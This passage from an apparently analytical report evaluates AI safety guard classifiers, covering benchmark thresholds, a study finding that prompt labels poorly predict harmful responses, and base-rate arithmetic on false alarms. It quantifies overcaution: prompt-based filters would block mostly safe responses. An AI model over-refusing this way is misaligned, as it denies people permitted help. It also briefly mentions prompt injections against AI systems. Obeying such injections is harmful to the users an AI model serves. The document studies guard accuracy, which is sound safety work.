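Choosing thresholds on the benchmarks hardly affects this gain, because the original guard's score of 72.8 also uses its best thresholds. The developers tested the thresholds on held-out halves of the benchmarks, but this cannot separate the two parts of the gain, because errors from both halves had already influenced the training data.

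A cleaner test would build the correction from errors on five benchmarks and measure the gain on the sixth. The multilingual version of the guard is not such a test, because its correction also came from errors on its own benchmark. The gain on new data could be much smaller. Guards that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on GuardZoo did far worse on sources held out of training.

### How often prompt and response labels differ

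The shortcut would do little harm if a prompt's label nearly always matched that of its response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 6,000 prompts to seven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. A language model judged whether each of the 41,944 usable responses complied with a malicious request. In a sample of 1,050 responses, its verdicts matched one human annotator's 95% of the time and another's 93% of the time.

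Prompt and response labels agreed on 50.46% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.06. Agreement was low mostly because harmful responses were rare. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful, so the two labels could have agreed on at most 51% of pairs. Some prompt labels also marked requests for harmful content, while others marked prompt injections, which are attempts to override a system's instructions and need not ask for anything harmful.

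The published totals imply that about 97% of the harmful responses followed prompts labelled malicious. A filter that blocked every such prompt would prevent nearly all the harmful responses, but only about 7% of the responses it prevented would have been harmful.

Whether a prompt gets a harmful response also depends on the chat model. At least one of the seven models responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. The other 491 prompts had both safe and harmful responses, so no label based on the prompt alone could be right for every model. These responses could serve as matched pairs, but different models wrote them, so writing style is again a problem.

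Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with responses, then tested them with and without the response, choosing a separate threshold for each. Four of the classifiers had an F1 of 0.65 to 0.70 with the response and 0.53 to 0.54 without it, so they kept about four fifths of their score. Llama Guard 3, which relied on the response most and was the most accurate when it was included, fell from 0.81 to 0.13.

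Any developer can easily run this test, but it is less conclusive than matched pairs. Some prompts are more likely to lead to a harmful response, and a classifier might rely on the prompt only when the response is missing.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Judging the prompt produces false alarms on safe responses, which are far more common than harmful ones. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the Llama and Qwen models responded harmfully to between 1.5% and 3.1% of prompts, and the three Gemma models to between 5.1% and 6.2%.

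Suppose 2% of 10,000 responses are harmful, and a guard catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of the safe ones:

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged responses, or 27%, are harmful. With the same guard, that share would be 22% if 1.5% of responses were harmful and 37% if 3.1% were. Harmful responses are probably much rarer than that in ordinary traffic, since more than half of the study's prompts were labeled malicious. If one response in a thousand were harmful, about 2% of the flags would be correct.

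This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their responses are unsafe. In the six HaloGuard benchmarks, nearly half of the responses are unsafe, and 84% of the released guard's flags are correct. If 2% of responses were harmful and the guard had the same recall (80.5%) and false-positive rate (14.3%), only about 10% of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because most everyday responses are easier to recognise as safe than those in a safety benchmark.

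At 2% harm and 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be 1.8% or lower for at least half of the flags to be correct. Anthropic's newest system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, so its false-positive rate can hardly be above 0.05%, a hundredth of the rate in the example. Its narrow policy makes a low rate easier to achieve, since few ordinary conversations involve anything close to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
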